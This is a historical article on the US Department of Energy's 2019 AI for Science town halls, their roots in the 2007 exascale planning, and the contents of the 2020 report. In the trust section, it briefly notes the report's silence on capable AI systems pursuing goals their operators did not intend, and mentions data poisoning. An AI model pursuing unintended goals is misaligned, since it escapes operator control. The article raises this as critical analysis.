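# The 2019 AI for Science Town Halls of the US Department of Energy's National Laboratories

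## How the 2007 exascale meetings led to the 2019 town halls

The AI for Science town halls were four planning meetings in 2019 about what artificial intelligence (AI) could do for scientific research and what the US Department of Energy (DOE) would have to build for it. Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories each hosted one between July and September, and the fourth was held in Washington in October. More than 1,000 US scientists and engineers attended, according to *AI for Science*, DOE's 2020 report on the meetings.

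The 2019 town halls matter mostly because their organizers hoped to start a large federal program for AI. In 2007 the same three laboratories had held a similar series on exascale computers, which perform a billion billion (10^18) operations per second, and a federal program worth billions of dollars eventually followed. DOE now leads a large AI program, the Genesis Mission, but it began only in November 2025. GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE's Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science* describes how the program calls on all 17 DOE laboratories.

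### How a laboratory meeting can become a federal program

DOE oversees the country's nuclear weapons and energy research, and it funds much of US physical science. It owns 17 national laboratories and hires contractors to run nearly all of them. UT-Battelle, for example, manages Oak Ridge. The laboratories employ their own scientists and operate user facilities, which are large instruments and computers that outside researchers can apply to use.

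Most of the money for basic research at the national laboratories comes from DOE's Office of Science, which divides it among programs for fields such as fusion, nuclear physics and high energy physics. The most relevant program here is Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR), which funds supercomputers, applied mathematics and computer science. ASCR has traditionally focused on high-performance computing (HPC), the use of very large machines to simulate physical systems such as the climate, a reactor core or an exploding star. An outside committee, the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC), formally advises ASCR. ASCAC has no money to spend, but writes reports in response to written questions from DOE, called charges.

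Laboratories cannot start federal programs. Congress appropriates the funds, usually after DOE has asked for them. Before asking, DOE needs a case that covers what the science would gain, whether the technology is feasible, roughly what the program would cost, and whether researchers outside the department want it. A town hall produces a first version of that case. Narrower workshops fill in the detail, the advisory committee reviews the result, and DOE can then write it into a budget request. The laboratories have a stake in the outcome because Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley house the Office of Science's big supercomputers, so a new computing program tends to mean new machines and staff for the people who organized the meetings.

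### Three meetings in 2007, a machine in 2022

In early 2007 the world's fastest computers had not yet reached a petaflop, a thousandth of exascale. ASCR nonetheless proposed a ten-year initiative on exascale simulation for energy, ecological sustainability and global security, and the three laboratories organized their meetings in response. The 2007 series therefore had a sponsor inside the department from the beginning, though people often remember it as the laboratories' idea.

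Horst Simon chaired the meeting at Berkeley on April 17–18, Thomas Zacharia the one at Oak Ridge on May 17–18, and Rick Stevens the one at Argonne on May 31 and June 1. About 450 people took part. Each meeting lasted a day and a half and combined invited talks with small-group sessions, five on applications (climate, energy, biology, socioeconomics and astrophysics) and four on technology (mathematics, software, hardware, and networks and security). Every group worked through the same eight questions, which included what scale of investment an outcome would need and what the major risks were. The last question was "What and who are missing?"

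The answers went into a joint report, *Modeling and Simulation at the Exascale for Energy and the Environment* (Simon, Zacharia and Stevens, 2007). It forecast that exascale machines would reach the market by about 2022 if the industry carried on as usual, or by about 2017 if the government invested, and that a machine would cost $100 million to $200 million. It estimated that hardware would need at least $100 million to $150 million a year for research, plus about $150 million a year to install successive systems. Software would need $100 million over five years, and mathematics $100 million to $200 million over a decade.

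The argument for a research program, rather than just buying a machine, was based on software. Individual processors had stopped getting much faster, so an exascale machine would need between 10 million and 100 million processor cores working at once. Scientific codes of the time could not divide their work among that many cores. They also had to stop and restart from the last saved state after a hardware failure, and a machine of that size would probably fail again before the restart finished. Computer vendors had little reason to solve these problems for a handful of government customers.

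On August 15, 2007, the three chairs presented the results to ASCAC. Their slides, which had the same title as the report, gave 2017, plus or minus two years, as the feasible date (Simon, Stevens and Zacharia, 2007). Funding was slow to follow, and in October 2007 *Challenges on the Path to Exaflop/s Computing* (Simon, 2007) listed seven obstacles, the first of which was the lack of any research program to support production computing beyond the petaflop level.

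Between November 2008 and October 2009, DOE held eight more workshops, called "grand challenges" workshops, each on a single field, from climate science to national security. In February 2010 it held another on the technologies that all the fields would need. A steering committee drawn from the laboratories visited vendors, and by March 2010 it had a plan for ASCAC. *A decadal DOE plan for providing exascale applications and technologies*, by Stevens, White and colleagues, set targets of intermediate machines in 2015, exascale machines in 2018, and working applications by 2020. An ASCAC subcommittee then reviewed the initiative, using the workshop reports and expert testimony. ASCAC's *Exascale subcommittee report* was favorable, citing the prospect of "transformative progress" in energy, national security and the environment.

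Five years later, in July 2015, President Obama created the National Strategic Computing Initiative, with an exascale machine as one of its goals. DOE formed its own Exascale Computing Initiative around the same time, and the initiative's main research component, the Exascale Computing Project (ECP), began in 2016. ECP had a budget of about $1.8 billion over seven years for applications, system software and joint hardware research with vendors. DOE bought the machines separately. The contract for the first, Frontier at Oak Ridge, was worth more than $600 million. Frontier passed the exascale mark in May 2022, and it opened to all of its allocation programs in April 2023, according to the minutes of ASCAC (2023).

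ECP started nine years after the first town hall, and a working machine, Frontier, arrived after fifteen. That was the year the 2007 report had forecast for an exascale machine under business as usual, and Frontier cost at least three times the top of the report's price range. The program may still have sped up the work, because the forecast extended the hardware trends of 2007 and those trends later weakened. But the outcome is a reason for caution about dates and prices that come from a town hall.

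How much credit the 2007 meetings deserve for the exascale program is less clear than the organizers of the 2019 town halls sometimes suggested. *AI for Science* (Stevens, 2019), a slide presentation from June of that year, described them as the town halls "that launched the Exascale Computing Initiative." Three months later, *AI for Science Town Halls* (Nichols, Stevens and Yelick, 2019), presented to ASCAC, described a longer sequence in which the meetings led to more than ten workshops, then to ASCAC's involvement, the national initiative and finally the exascale program. US planning also had other starting points. The Department of Energy's *A DOE Laboratory plan for providing exascale* dates it to the spring of 2007 and lists the meetings alongside hardware and software studies by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The meetings probably gave the idea early supporters and a written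 document, and many people then probably spent most of a decade using that support to secure a budget.

### What the 2007 report had to say about AI

Stevens liked to point out that the 2007 meetings had overlooked AI. On July 30, 2019, a week after the first AI town hall, he told a computing conference in Chicago that in the 2007 report "AI was never mentioned at all; machine learning was not mentioned" and that data was "just barely mentioned" (HPCwire, *PEARC19 Keynote Charts Path to Flipped Scientific Method of In Silico Advancement*, 2019).

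The text supports Stevens on AI. Neither "artificial intelligence" nor "machine learning" occurs in the executive summary, the introduction, or the chapters on biology, software and cyberinfrastructure, where one would look first. But Stevens was unfair about the treatment of data in the report, which he had co-written. The software chapter has a passage on a coming "data tsunami," with exascale applications producing several terabytes a second, and the mathematics chapter includes a complaint that data analysis lags far behind the ability to produce data. Still, these passages are mainly about storing, moving, protecting and viewing data. The software chapter proposes automatic pattern identification, but only to shrink simulation output enough to fit on disks. The different idea of training a model on that output, so that the model could be used in place of the simulation, became central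 in 2019.

The omission is odd because Argonne had long worked on an older kind of AI. From the 1960s to the mid-2000s, a group there worked on automated theorem proving, in which a program derives proofs from rules that people have written down. In 1996 the group's program EQP settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra, after eight days of computing. But progress after that was slow, as Stevens told the Chicago audience, and such symbolic methods had not changed how most scientists worked.

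### Why the laboratories moved in 2019

One reason for the town halls was that the exascale program had reached the buying stage. *AI for Science*, a presentation that ASCR head Barbara Helland gave in October 2019, listed vendors for the first three US exascale systems, which were due for delivery to Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore between 2021 and 2023. If 2007 is any guide, planning for a successor has to start long before the current program ends. Nichols and colleagues told ASCAC that they were looking for "ideas for the next big thing, complementing exascale."

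Deep learning was the obvious candidate. It trains neural networks, programs with many layers of adjustable numbers, on large sets of examples. Before 2012, the best programs mislabeled more than 25% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection. By 2015 the error rate was under 5%, lower than that of people. Researchers were also using similar methods across DOE's own research. Helland's examples included a Princeton and Harvard project to forecast the disruptions that halt fusion reactions, and a search by Argonne and the University of Cambridge that combined simulation, data mining and machine learning to pick five promising solar-cell dyes from nearly 10,000 candidates. Stevens reported that a trained model could imitate simulations of the cosmic microwave background about 1,000 times faster than the simulations ran.

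Exascale simulation and deep learning also turned out to suit the same hardware. On Summit, Oak Ridge's supercomputer before Frontier, a team trained a network to find extreme weather in the output of global climate simulations and sustained 10^18 operations per second. The work won a 2018 Gordon Bell Prize, which Nichols, Stevens and Yelick mentioned in *AI for Science* at the Washington meeting. This did not make Summit an exascale machine in the usual sense, because the network used 16-bit numbers and simulations generally need 64-bit ones, which take far more work per operation. But the laboratories could now argue that the computers they were about to receive would serve AI as well.

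AI could also bring new users to those computers. Argonne was upgrading its X-ray source, the Advanced Photon Source, to be 100 to 1,000 times brighter, and Stevens expected it to produce more data than people could handle, faster than they could react. Experimenters in that position need software to reduce data near the instrument and steer the measurement as it runs. Nichols and colleagues thought that DOE's experimental scientists, who had never been the main users of its supercomputers, could become major ones. This mattered because the program was seeking support across the Office of Science.

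ASCR had already covered deep learning for big data in a January 2015 workshop, and in January 2018 its applied mathematics program had set out six research priorities for scientific machine learning, including models consistent with known physics and results that scientists can interpret. But these efforts were within one program and much smaller than what the laboratories had in mind.

The politics had meanwhile become favorable. On February 11, 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which directed federal agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority within their missions. The order provided no new money, but any agency with an AI proposal could cite it, and both Helland and the town hall chairs put its policy statement near the front of their slides. The chairs also told ASCAC that about 35 countries had AI strategies and that China's strategy got the most attention.

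DOE was also setting up an Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office to coordinate work on AI across the department and speed up its use. DOE announced the office in September 2019, after Argonne and Oak Ridge had held their town halls, and Stevens had been presenting the plan since June, so the office can't have prompted the town halls. With the new office, though, the laboratories were no longer the only ones in the department drawing up plans for AI.

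### What the organizers said they wanted

The town halls shared leaders with the exascale campaign as well as a format. Stevens chaired again in 2019, now with Jeff Nichols of Oak Ridge and Kathy Yelick of Berkeley. Nichols had helped with the 2007 report, and he and Yelick had both sat on the steering committee behind the 2010 exascale plan. That August, the trade publication HPCwire interviewed Stevens about a strategy, and eventually an implementation plan, "not unlike the Exascale Initiative." The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AI next exascale* repeated those words when it drew attention to the interview.

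Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Science Town Hall*, the announcement for the August meeting, stated that the goal was to "dramatically accelerate our approaches to scientific discovery," improve competitiveness and open new lines of inquiry. It called for large-scale uses of AI that would draw on data and problems specific to DOE. This restriction was sensible because the department could not expect to outspend the technology companies on AI in general.

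Stevens expected that within ten years trained models would begin to replace data, and software would work semi-autonomously on many scientific questions. In Chicago he described a "flipped scientific method" for drug discovery, in which computers do most of the searching, robots run the few remaining experiments, and "experiments are the last resort." He thought deep learning needed too much data to be the long-term answer, and that scientists needed models that could give a confidence level for each prediction and an understandable explanation of what they had learned.

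The organizers did not settle what form a program would take. Nichols and colleagues asked whether science needed a few large efforts with big machines, as exascale had, or "many thousands of small teams." The time horizon also lengthened, from the next 5 to 10 years in Stevens's June slides to 10 years and more by September.

The June plan called for four meetings on roughly the same topics in different parts of the country, so that people could attend locally, and for a report "to guide strategic planning at Labs and DOE." Stevens expected about 200 people at each meeting, and listed Argonne for July, Denver for August, Berkeley for September and Washington for October. The August meeting moved to Oak Ridge, and all four meetings drew more than 200 people.

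## The four meetings, July to October 2019

Each of the three co-chairs managed computing at a national laboratory. The Department of Energy's *Agenda* (2019), a booklet for the Washington meeting, includes their biographies. Jeff Nichols oversaw the Oak Ridge center that ran Summit, then the world's most powerful supercomputer. Kathy Yelick oversaw Berkeley's supercomputer center and ESnet, the network that connects DOE's laboratories. Rick Stevens was Argonne's associate director for computing, environment and life sciences, and led a cancer project within ECP.

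Division directors Valerie Taylor at Argonne, Barney Maccabe at Oak Ridge and David Brown at Berkeley worked with them. The three summarized the small-group sessions in Washington and are listed first among their laboratories' chapter leads in DOE's 2020 report. The department's contact was Barbara Helland, the head of ASCR, who would receive the report and was also leading DOE's exascale initiative. She spoke at the start of the Argonne and Berkeley meetings and opened and closed the one in Washington.

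The co-chairs invited research staff from universities, laboratories and industry. Participants paid their own expenses. Space was limited, so the organizers prioritized places across the laboratories. They announced in advance that the meetings would cover scientific and technical questions about data but not data policy.

### From Argonne to Washington

| Meeting | Dates in 2019 | Small-group sessions, day one | Small-group sessions, day two | Registrations |
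|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne | July 22–23 | 9 | 8 | 357 |
| Oak Ridge | August 20–21 | 9 | 8 | 330 |
| Berkeley | September 11–12 | 20 | 13 | 349 |
| Washington | October 22–23 | 8 | 7 | 273 |

The Argonne meeting took place at the laboratory's Advanced Photon Source. Congressman Bill Foster of Illinois, a former particle physicist, gave introductory remarks. Stevens then spoke for an hour on the opportunities for AI in science, and three Argonne researchers gave 20-minute talks on work already under way: Salman Habib on cosmology, Ian Foster on materials and Rao Kotamarthi on climate. The organizers ran two parallel sessions each on materials research and imaging because of actual or expected interest in those topics.

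At Oak Ridge, Steve Binkley spoke for DOE headquarters, and David Womble, who directed the laboratory's AI program, gave the keynote. The example talks were more applied than Argonne's, with Sergei Kalinin on microscopy, Tom Kurfess on manufacturing and Georgia Tourassi on health. Oak Ridge also split energy and engineering into more sessions. Fusion, transportation, manufacturing, and power generation and distribution each had their own, whereas at Argonne fusion had shared a session with wind, solar and fossil energy. Thomas Zacharia, who had chaired the 2007 meeting at Oak Ridge, welcomed people back on the second day.

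Berkeley had 33 sessions, almost twice as many as Argonne or Oak Ridge. It had separate sessions on cosmology, particle physics and accelerators, while Argonne had a single session on fundamental physics. It also split environmental science into climate, water and the subsurface, and biology into microbiomes, synthetic biology and health. On the second day, some topics had their own sessions for the first time, including learning from limited data, and cybersecurity and privacy. Narrower groups can produce more specific proposals, but each Berkeley group had only five minutes to present to the whole meeting, compared with ten at Argonne and Oak Ridge.

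The Washington meeting, held in a downtown hotel, had the more political theme of what AI for science could do "to Move the Country Forward." Chris Fall, the director of the Office of Science, spoke on the first morning, and Paul Dabbar, DOE's under secretary for science, on the second. The program also included outside analysts, among them Claire Curry of Bloomberg New Energy Finance, who assessed AI in the energy sector. Her abstract was less enthusiastic than most of the program. She wrote that companies were adopting AI quickly, but that "the benefits are difficult to quantify" and commercial projects were slow to appear.

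Two panels were held only at the Washington meeting. In the first, Stevens questioned people from Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq, startups designing chips specifically for AI. Cerebras had recently announced the world's largest computer chip. The choice of hardware was an open question for the laboratories because, according to the co-chairs' slides, nobody knew which of the new platforms would be good for science. The second panel compared AI strategies across the government. Lynne Parker of the White House science office moderated, and the speakers came from DOE, the National Security Agency, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. The online agenda, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence for Science Town Hall Meeting* (2019), ends with the co-chairs presenting AI "killer applications," followed by a working lunch to coordinate the report.

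### How the sessions worked

The three laboratory meetings followed the same plan. The first morning consisted of talks to the whole audience. Participants then took their lunch into domain breakouts, which were small-group sessions on a scientific field. These lasted between two and a half and four hours, and participants returned in the afternoon to hear a short report from every group. The second morning consisted of crosscut breakouts on needs shared by many fields, such as software, data and hardware, followed by another round of reports.

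Each session was supposed to have two scientific co-leads, a scientific scribe and a technical writer, according to Globus, a research data service whose co-founder, Ian Foster, spoke at Argonne. The technical writers could help the organizers meet their stated goal, which was to "quickly produce one integrated report."

Before the July meeting, Calafiura (2019), in *"Fundamental Physics" session @ July 22-23 DOE "AI for Science" Town Hall*, wrote to several physics mailing lists on behalf of that session's organizers. They had set up shared documents for four areas of physics, a template for slides and a short survey for scientists "of all levels." To "make the strongest case possible" for AI in fundamental physics, they asked for problems that AI could help with in 3 to 5 years and in 10 to 15 years. The deadline was July 14, nine days after the message reached one of the lists. The request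 was reasonable before a planning meeting, but it would not elicit many reasons to doubt that AI could help.

The organizers gave the groups written prompts, called charge questions, so that they could compare and merge the answers. For a domain session, Nichols and colleagues listed five:

- What is the challenge problem?
- Why is it important to science or society?
- How would AI help, meaning what kind of AI is critical, and why?
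- What is the scale, including the size of the data and the cost of the computing?
- What is the timeframe: 3, 5 or 10 years?

Crosscut groups had to describe a problem, explain its importance and name the applications that needed it solved. They also had to answer "Why DOE?" by citing the department's expertise, facilities and habit of working in large teams.

At Oak Ridge, for example, a crosscut group on the numerical side of machine learning made four proposals. One was to save computing time by using less precise numbers where possible. The group thought this could allow more detailed models with the same amount of computing, but asked how anyone would verify that the results were still meaningful. Another was to make models more robust, so that small disturbances in the data would not change their outputs much. The group wanted shared test problems in the first 3 to 5 years and a rigorous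 theory for choosing a network's design after 10 to 15 years. It said science differs from industry because its data and noise are different and its mistakes can have worse consequences.

The questions that Nichols and colleagues showed ASCAC in 2019 did not include the 2007 questions about investment and major risks. The closest was about computing cost, which is only part of a program's cost. The sessions were therefore better suited to collecting ambitious ideas than to deciding which ones deserved funding first.

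### "Universe: The Movie"

The cosmology and astrophysics session at Berkeley, led by Uros Seljak and Habib, answered all five domain questions with a proposal called "Universe: The Movie."

The problem was to reconstruct the history of the visible universe from the Big Bang to today, and then predict its future. The reconstruction would have to fit all the existing observations at once, including the positions and velocities of galaxies, maps of dark matter, the distribution of gas, and X-ray data. The group wanted to use it to narrow down what dark energy and dark matter are, and whether the early universe went through inflation, a brief period of extremely fast expansion. The group estimated that the reconstruction would add several times as much information as two major sky surveys, DESI and LSST, combined.

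Cosmologists often summarize a survey with two-point correlations, which measure how much more often pairs of galaxies lie a given distance apart than they would by chance. These summaries discard information about more complicated patterns, such as filaments. The group proposed to recover this information by combining statistical methods and simulations with AI, including generative models, which learn to produce realistic examples of the data. A trained model could already work 1,000 times faster than conventional methods at creating maps of how hot gas affects the background radiation left over from the Big Bang.

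The scale came from the size of the surveys, which cover a volume about 10 gigaparsecs (33 billion light-years) on each side and resolve features of about 1 megaparsec (3.3 million light-years). Each side is therefore 10,000 times the smallest feature, and the volume contains 10^12 cells of that size. The group expected the data to reach about 100 petabytes. Researchers would also have to test many combinations of the unknown physical quantities against the observations. That would take about 100 exascale-class simulations, with surrogate models (trained stand-ins for a simulation) covering much of the remaining work. The timeframe was ten years.

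These are order-of-magnitude figures. The group promised detail "down to our own galaxy," but the Milky Way is only about 100,000 light-years across, so it would fill a small part of one cell at the stated resolution. The slides also give no running time for a simulation, so 100 simulations could take a few weeks or several years on an exascale machine. Still, the proposal was specific enough for other cosmologists to argue with. When Stevens, Taylor and colleagues summarized the results in April 2020, they still listed a movie of the universe "from its earliest moments until today" among the expected outcomes for high energy physics.

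### From session notes to draft chapters

By mid-September the laboratories had notes and slides from 67 sessions, many of them on overlapping subjects. Nichols and colleagues told ASCAC that groups for seven domains and seven crosscuts would each condense the material from all three meetings into a six-page summary and a 12-slide presentation. Participants in Washington would then review and adjust the drafts, and the final versions would become the report to ASCR.

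Less than six weeks separated the end of the Berkeley meeting from the start of the Washington one. The Washington sessions mixed domains and crosscuts and were shorter than the earlier ones, lasting an hour and three-quarters on the first day and an hour and a half on the second. Taylor, Maccabe and Brown then summarized all of a day's sessions in half an hour. The schedule allowed enough time to catch errors and obvious omissions, but probably not to reconsider what a chapter should argue.

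The 15 Washington sessions match 15 of the 16 chapters in the 2020 report, all but the one on fusion. In September the co-chairs still planned Washington sessions on fusion and fundamental physics, but the October agenda has sessions on nuclear and high energy physics and none on fusion. The fusion chapter does not seem to have had the same public check in Washington as the others, though it did have outside input. It drew on sessions at Oak Ridge and Berkeley, both with co-leads from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, and it cites a separate workshop on fusion and machine learning from that spring. One of the report's chapter leads, David Humphreys, worked at General Atomics, which operates a large fusion experiment for DOE.

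### How many people took part

On the first morning in Washington, Nichols, Stevens and Yelick showed the registration figures in the table above, which total 1,309. They also counted all 17 DOE laboratories, 39 companies, more than 90 universities and about 100 people online. The figure of 273 for Washington cannot have been a count of attendance, because that meeting had only just begun.

The co-chairs' September slides had slightly different numbers: 357 participants at Argonne, 319 at Oak Ridge, and 358 in person at Berkeley with another 121 online. The differences are too small to matter, and the organizers were probably using lists from different dates. No-shows could explain the lower figure for Oak Ridge, but not the one for Berkeley, where the September count is nine higher than the later one.

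Double counting matters more, because anyone who registered for both Argonne and Washington adds two to the total of 1,309. Many people must have registered for more than one meeting, since co-leads and officials went from one to the next. The combined list of registrants in the 2020 report has about 1,140 names, and a few people appear twice under different spellings, which suggests that at least 170 registrations were repeats.

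The report's claim that "more than 1,000" scientists and engineers attended is therefore plausible, since it would be true if no more than about one in eight of the people on the list stayed away. insideHPC's *Argonne Publishes AI for Science Report* (2020) repeated that figure when the report came out in February. The ASCAC report on AI for science, published by the Department of Energy in September 2020, gives the number as "over 1300 scientists", which appears to count every registration as a different person. The list also includes people who were not scientists, among them laboratory communications staff, a congressional aide and a reporter from *Science* magazine.

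### Who was represented, and who stood to gain

The three host laboratories account for about half the names on the list, with 221 from Argonne, 195 from Oak Ridge and 143 from Berkeley. All DOE laboratories together account for about 70%. Sandia and Los Alamos, which do much of the country's nuclear weapons research, had roughly 60 and 50. Some other laboratories, such as Ames and Jefferson with three names each, barely took part. Holding meetings at laboratories made this imbalance likely, since local staff could attend without a travel budget.

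Many of the companies present sold computers or chips, including NVIDIA, Intel, IBM, AMD, Cray, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and could expect to bid on whatever DOE decided to buy. Businesses that might use the results also attended, including GlaxoSmithKline, General Electric and the utility Southern Company. The companies that led AI research had a small presence. Google Research had three people on the list, while OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook had none. One of the three was Ashish Vaswani, first author on the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

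An obvious objection to the town halls is that the organizers were gathering support for a program that would benefit their own laboratories, particularly the divisions the co-chairs managed. Before the meetings, Stevens had also presented Argonne's partnership with Cerebras to develop an AI computing platform, and in Washington he moderated the panel on which Cerebras appeared.

The organizers did not hide any of this, and there are good reasons for laboratories to do such planning. They operate the machines and know what they can do, and few outsiders could estimate what an X-ray source or a climate model needs. The meetings also drew a wide range of people. Six Office of Science programs took part, as did DOE's offices for renewable energy and nuclear weapons, and four people from its new AI office registered. A computing division could not easily have invented proposals as detailed as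 the ones from cosmology or fusion. At Oak Ridge, 13 of the 17 sessions had a co-lead from a DOE laboratory other than the three hosts, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's list.

However, the hosts had more control later, when people were deciding what to keep. Every co-lead in Washington came from Argonne, Oak Ridge or Berkeley. So did 79 of the 85 people on the report's writing team, and only two of the other six were from universities. Participants from elsewhere could suggest ideas and comment on drafts, but the hosts' employees mostly chose which ideas went into the chapters and how to describe them.

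The breadth of participation is good evidence that researchers in many fields saw uses for AI and would work on them if DOE paid, but much weaker evidence that DOE needed a new program as large as its exascale effort. Most of the participants worked for the department's laboratories, and many of the rest hoped for its grants or contracts, so they had little reason to argue against more funding. The charge questions also included no comparison of an AI program with other uses of the same money.

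## What the 2020 report said

The 2020 report to Helland's program is about 200 pages long, with 16 chapters in four groups. Three chapters cover materials, environmental and life sciences, and three cover high energy physics, nuclear physics and fusion. Six cover engineering, instruments and infrastructure, including factories, the power grid and X-ray imaging. The other four cover mathematical foundations, software, data and hardware, which every field would need.

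Every chapter has the same five parts: the state of the art, the grand challenges, the advances expected in the next decade, ways to speed up development, and the expected outcomes. None is dedicated to costs or to reasons an idea might fail, so these come up only where the writers chose to raise them.

The report defines AI broadly, to include statistics, data analysis and automated control as well as machine learning. By that definition, AI was not new to DOE's scientists. Fusion researchers, for example, had been training models on experimental data since the early 1990s. Most of the proposals were to do far more of this, and to put trained models inside simulations, laboratories and instruments instead of using them only to analyze results afterward.

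### Surrogate models inside simulations

Researchers build a surrogate model by running a slow simulation many times with different inputs, then training a neural network on the results to predict the output from the input. The network can then replace the whole simulation or just its slowest part. For example, a climate model might keep its equations for the large-scale movement of air and use a network for clouds too small for it to resolve.

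The high energy physics chapter has the clearest numbers. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, compare what their detectors record with simulated collisions. After the collider's next upgrade, simulating one collision could take about a trillion arithmetic operations, and the physicists would like a trillion simulated collisions. An exascale computer would need about 12 days for that at full speed, which real programs rarely get close to. The chapter aims for a surrogate that is about as accurate but needs only a billion operations per collision, which would cut the 12 days to 17 minutes. The output would still fill about an exabyte (a million terabytes), which is a good reason to analyze the collisions as the computer produces them, as the chapter also proposes.

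It is hard to know when to trust a surrogate. A network can be badly wrong about inputs unlike its training data, and the foundations chapter includes proofs of how far a model can extrapolate in its list of unsolved problems. Some extrapolation works. A team led by Iowa State and Berkeley researchers trained a network on supercomputer calculations of nuclear binding energies, used it to estimate values more precisely than the calculations could, and checked the estimates against other methods. The software chapter proposes the more cautious approach of running the surrogate alongside the original code and switching over only once their results agree closely enough.

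Surrogates also take a lot of computing to train. The manufacturing chapter estimates that training one could take hundreds or thousands of runs of simulations that already need nearly an exascale machine. The amount of computing saved therefore depends on how often people reuse the surrogate, and the chapter calls for ways to transfer a trained model from one machine or material to another.

### Self-driving laboratories

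In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The software starts with a model of, say, how a material's composition affects its stability, and selects an experiment that looks promising or whose result the model cannot predict well. The robots make and measure the sample, and the software updates the model with the result before choosing the next experiment. This approach is attractive because chemists could never test every possible compound, so choosing experiments well matters more than running them quickly.

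The materials chapter uses batteries as its example. It took 14 years to get from one cathode material, lithium manganese oxide, to nickel-manganese-cobalt materials, and the chapter says machine learning could cut such a step to less than 5 years. It gives no calculation for this. It also lists the discovery of new materials "1000x faster" among its expected outcomes, which would reduce 14 years to about five days. The two figures cannot be estimates of the same thing, and the chapter does not explain how they relate.

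The data chapter gives a third version in a scenario set in 2030. DOE scientists ask an AI system for a cheap solid-state battery for vehicles. The system uses the scientific literature and 40 years of experimental data to suggest some families of materials, but with high uncertainty. The scientists then have it design and run simulations and automated laboratory experiments, and within weeks they know enough to consider large-scale manufacturing.

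According to the chapter, this was still a long way off. Outside a few narrow fields, the necessary data collections did not exist, and laboratories that could generate data under AI direction were only prototypes. Scientists also tend not to publish failed experiments, so the literature contains too few of them for training a model. The biology chapter calls the lack of data "by far the largest threat" to its plans, and includes a warning that robots without careful experimental design would just produce a lot of low-value data.

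### Filtering data and steering instruments

Some instruments produce data faster than anyone can store it. Each detector at the upgraded collider will generate petabytes per second, of which physicists can keep about 10 gigabytes, or roughly one part in 100,000. The first stage of filtering has to discard 99.9% of the data within 10 microseconds. Fixed rules can select the events that physicists know to look for. The hope was that trained models would also keep rare or unexpected ones.

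A model that can interpret data this quickly can also steer the instrument while the experiment is running. At an X-ray source or a microscope, it could find the interesting part of a sample and direct the measurement there. In fusion, a trained model could already interpret data during experiments. It ran in the control system of DIII-D, the experiment General Atomics operates, and could warn of a disruption several hundred milliseconds ahead, which may be enough time for the system to respond.

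According to the introduction, the most urgent commercial uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, need a response within milliseconds, while some DOE instruments need one in about 100 nanoseconds. It gives the difference as "over 100,000 times," but a millisecond is only 10,000 times as long as 100 nanoseconds. The argument still holds because light travels only 30 meters in 100 nanoseconds, which leaves no time to consult a distant supercomputer. The model has to run on a chip next to the detector, and the report's term for this is AI "at the edge." Companies had little reason to design chips for such speeds, so this was one of the better arguments for a DOE program.

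### Models that know some physics

An ordinary neural network isn't built to obey physical laws. It may learn to recognize a molecule in one position but fail when the molecule is rotated, and its predictions can violate conservation of energy. The foundations chapter lists several remedies.

One is to change what the training rewards. Training adjusts a network to reduce an error score, which normally measures only the distance between predictions and data. Researchers can add a term for breaking a known law:

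error = (mismatch with the data) + λ × (violation of the law)

The number λ sets how much weight the law gets in training. A network trained this way can still violate the law a little if that improves the fit to the data. A stricter method is to design the network so that it cannot violate the law. Some networks, for example, treat a molecule the same way in every orientation, so they need training examples of it in only one. Researchers can also generate training data with existing simulations, which obey the laws.

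Scientists often have few measurements, and the chapter expressed hope that built-in knowledge would let models learn from "orders of magnitude less data." It also said that all these methods had limitations and needed much more research. The fusion chapter still named this approach as the direction with potentially the highest payoff in its field, partly because scientists find it hard to interpret predictions from models that contain no physics.

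### Trust, and taking people out of the loop

Chapter 10, on foundations, has the report's main discussion of safety, under the name "assurance." Assurance means establishing whether and when people can trust a model for a particular job. Womble (2020), one of the report's chapter leads, called it "mission critical" in a talk in March. According to the chapter, practical machine learning "remains predominantly an art."

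The chapter covers three problems in some detail. First, models often give no reliable measure of their own uncertainty, and changes to an image too small for a person to see can make a model misclassify it. Bayesian neural networks, the best-known remedy, need too much computing for many problems. Second, it is hard to explain what a model has learned in terms that a scientist could check. Third, a model can give correct answers by relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the cause. More data of the same kind may not reveal this. According to the chapter, the model usually has to form a hypothesis about what would happen if something were different, and then design an experiment to test it.

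The computer science chapter adds that some problems have no general solution. For example, no program can detect every possible computer virus, however much data or computing power it has.

Other passages favor much less human control. The introduction says the "most exciting" possibilities for new imaging instruments go beyond experiments with a human in the loop. It also calls removing the human "increasingly necessary" for defending infrastructure against digital attacks, which happen in milliseconds. One goal in the computer science chapter is hardware and software that could be designed and run "without significant human involvement."

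These positions are compatible if assurance comes first, and the introduction calls for new testing methods before operators entrust critical services to AI. It also treats verifiable trust as being as important as the capabilities themselves. But chapter 10 does not specify a test that a system must pass before its operators step back, or who would decide. The chapters also call for different amounts of supervision. In the materials chapter, expert scientists stay in the loop even for autonomous experiments, while in the data chapter people oversee the whole system.

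A more serious weakness is that the introduction proposes the same techniques for laboratories and the power grid. If software steers an X-ray experiment badly, a team loses some time on the instrument. A similar mistake on the grid could leave a city without electricity, so software used there needs much stronger evidence of safety.

The report does cover several other risks. An attacker could corrupt training data or feed false readings to sensors. Someone could work out private medical details from a model trained on patient records, even if the patients' names had been removed. The biology chapter proposes that DOE's laboratories test medical AI for bias and check that it works equally well for different groups of patients.

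The report gives misuse much less attention. One goal in the biology chapter is to "build life to spec," meaning to design organisms for a chosen purpose. The chapter acknowledges that engineering ecosystems would require rigorous biosecurity, but it treats biosecurity mainly as another problem for AI to help solve and does not discuss someone using the same tools to design a pathogen. The chapters on computer science and foundations do not discuss the possibility that a capable system might pursue goals its operators did not intend. Chapter 10 mentions artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities, only as a possible ultimate goal of AI research. Such omissions were common in 2020, but they matter in a plan to give software control of laboratories and infrastructure.

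### Two roadmaps and no budget

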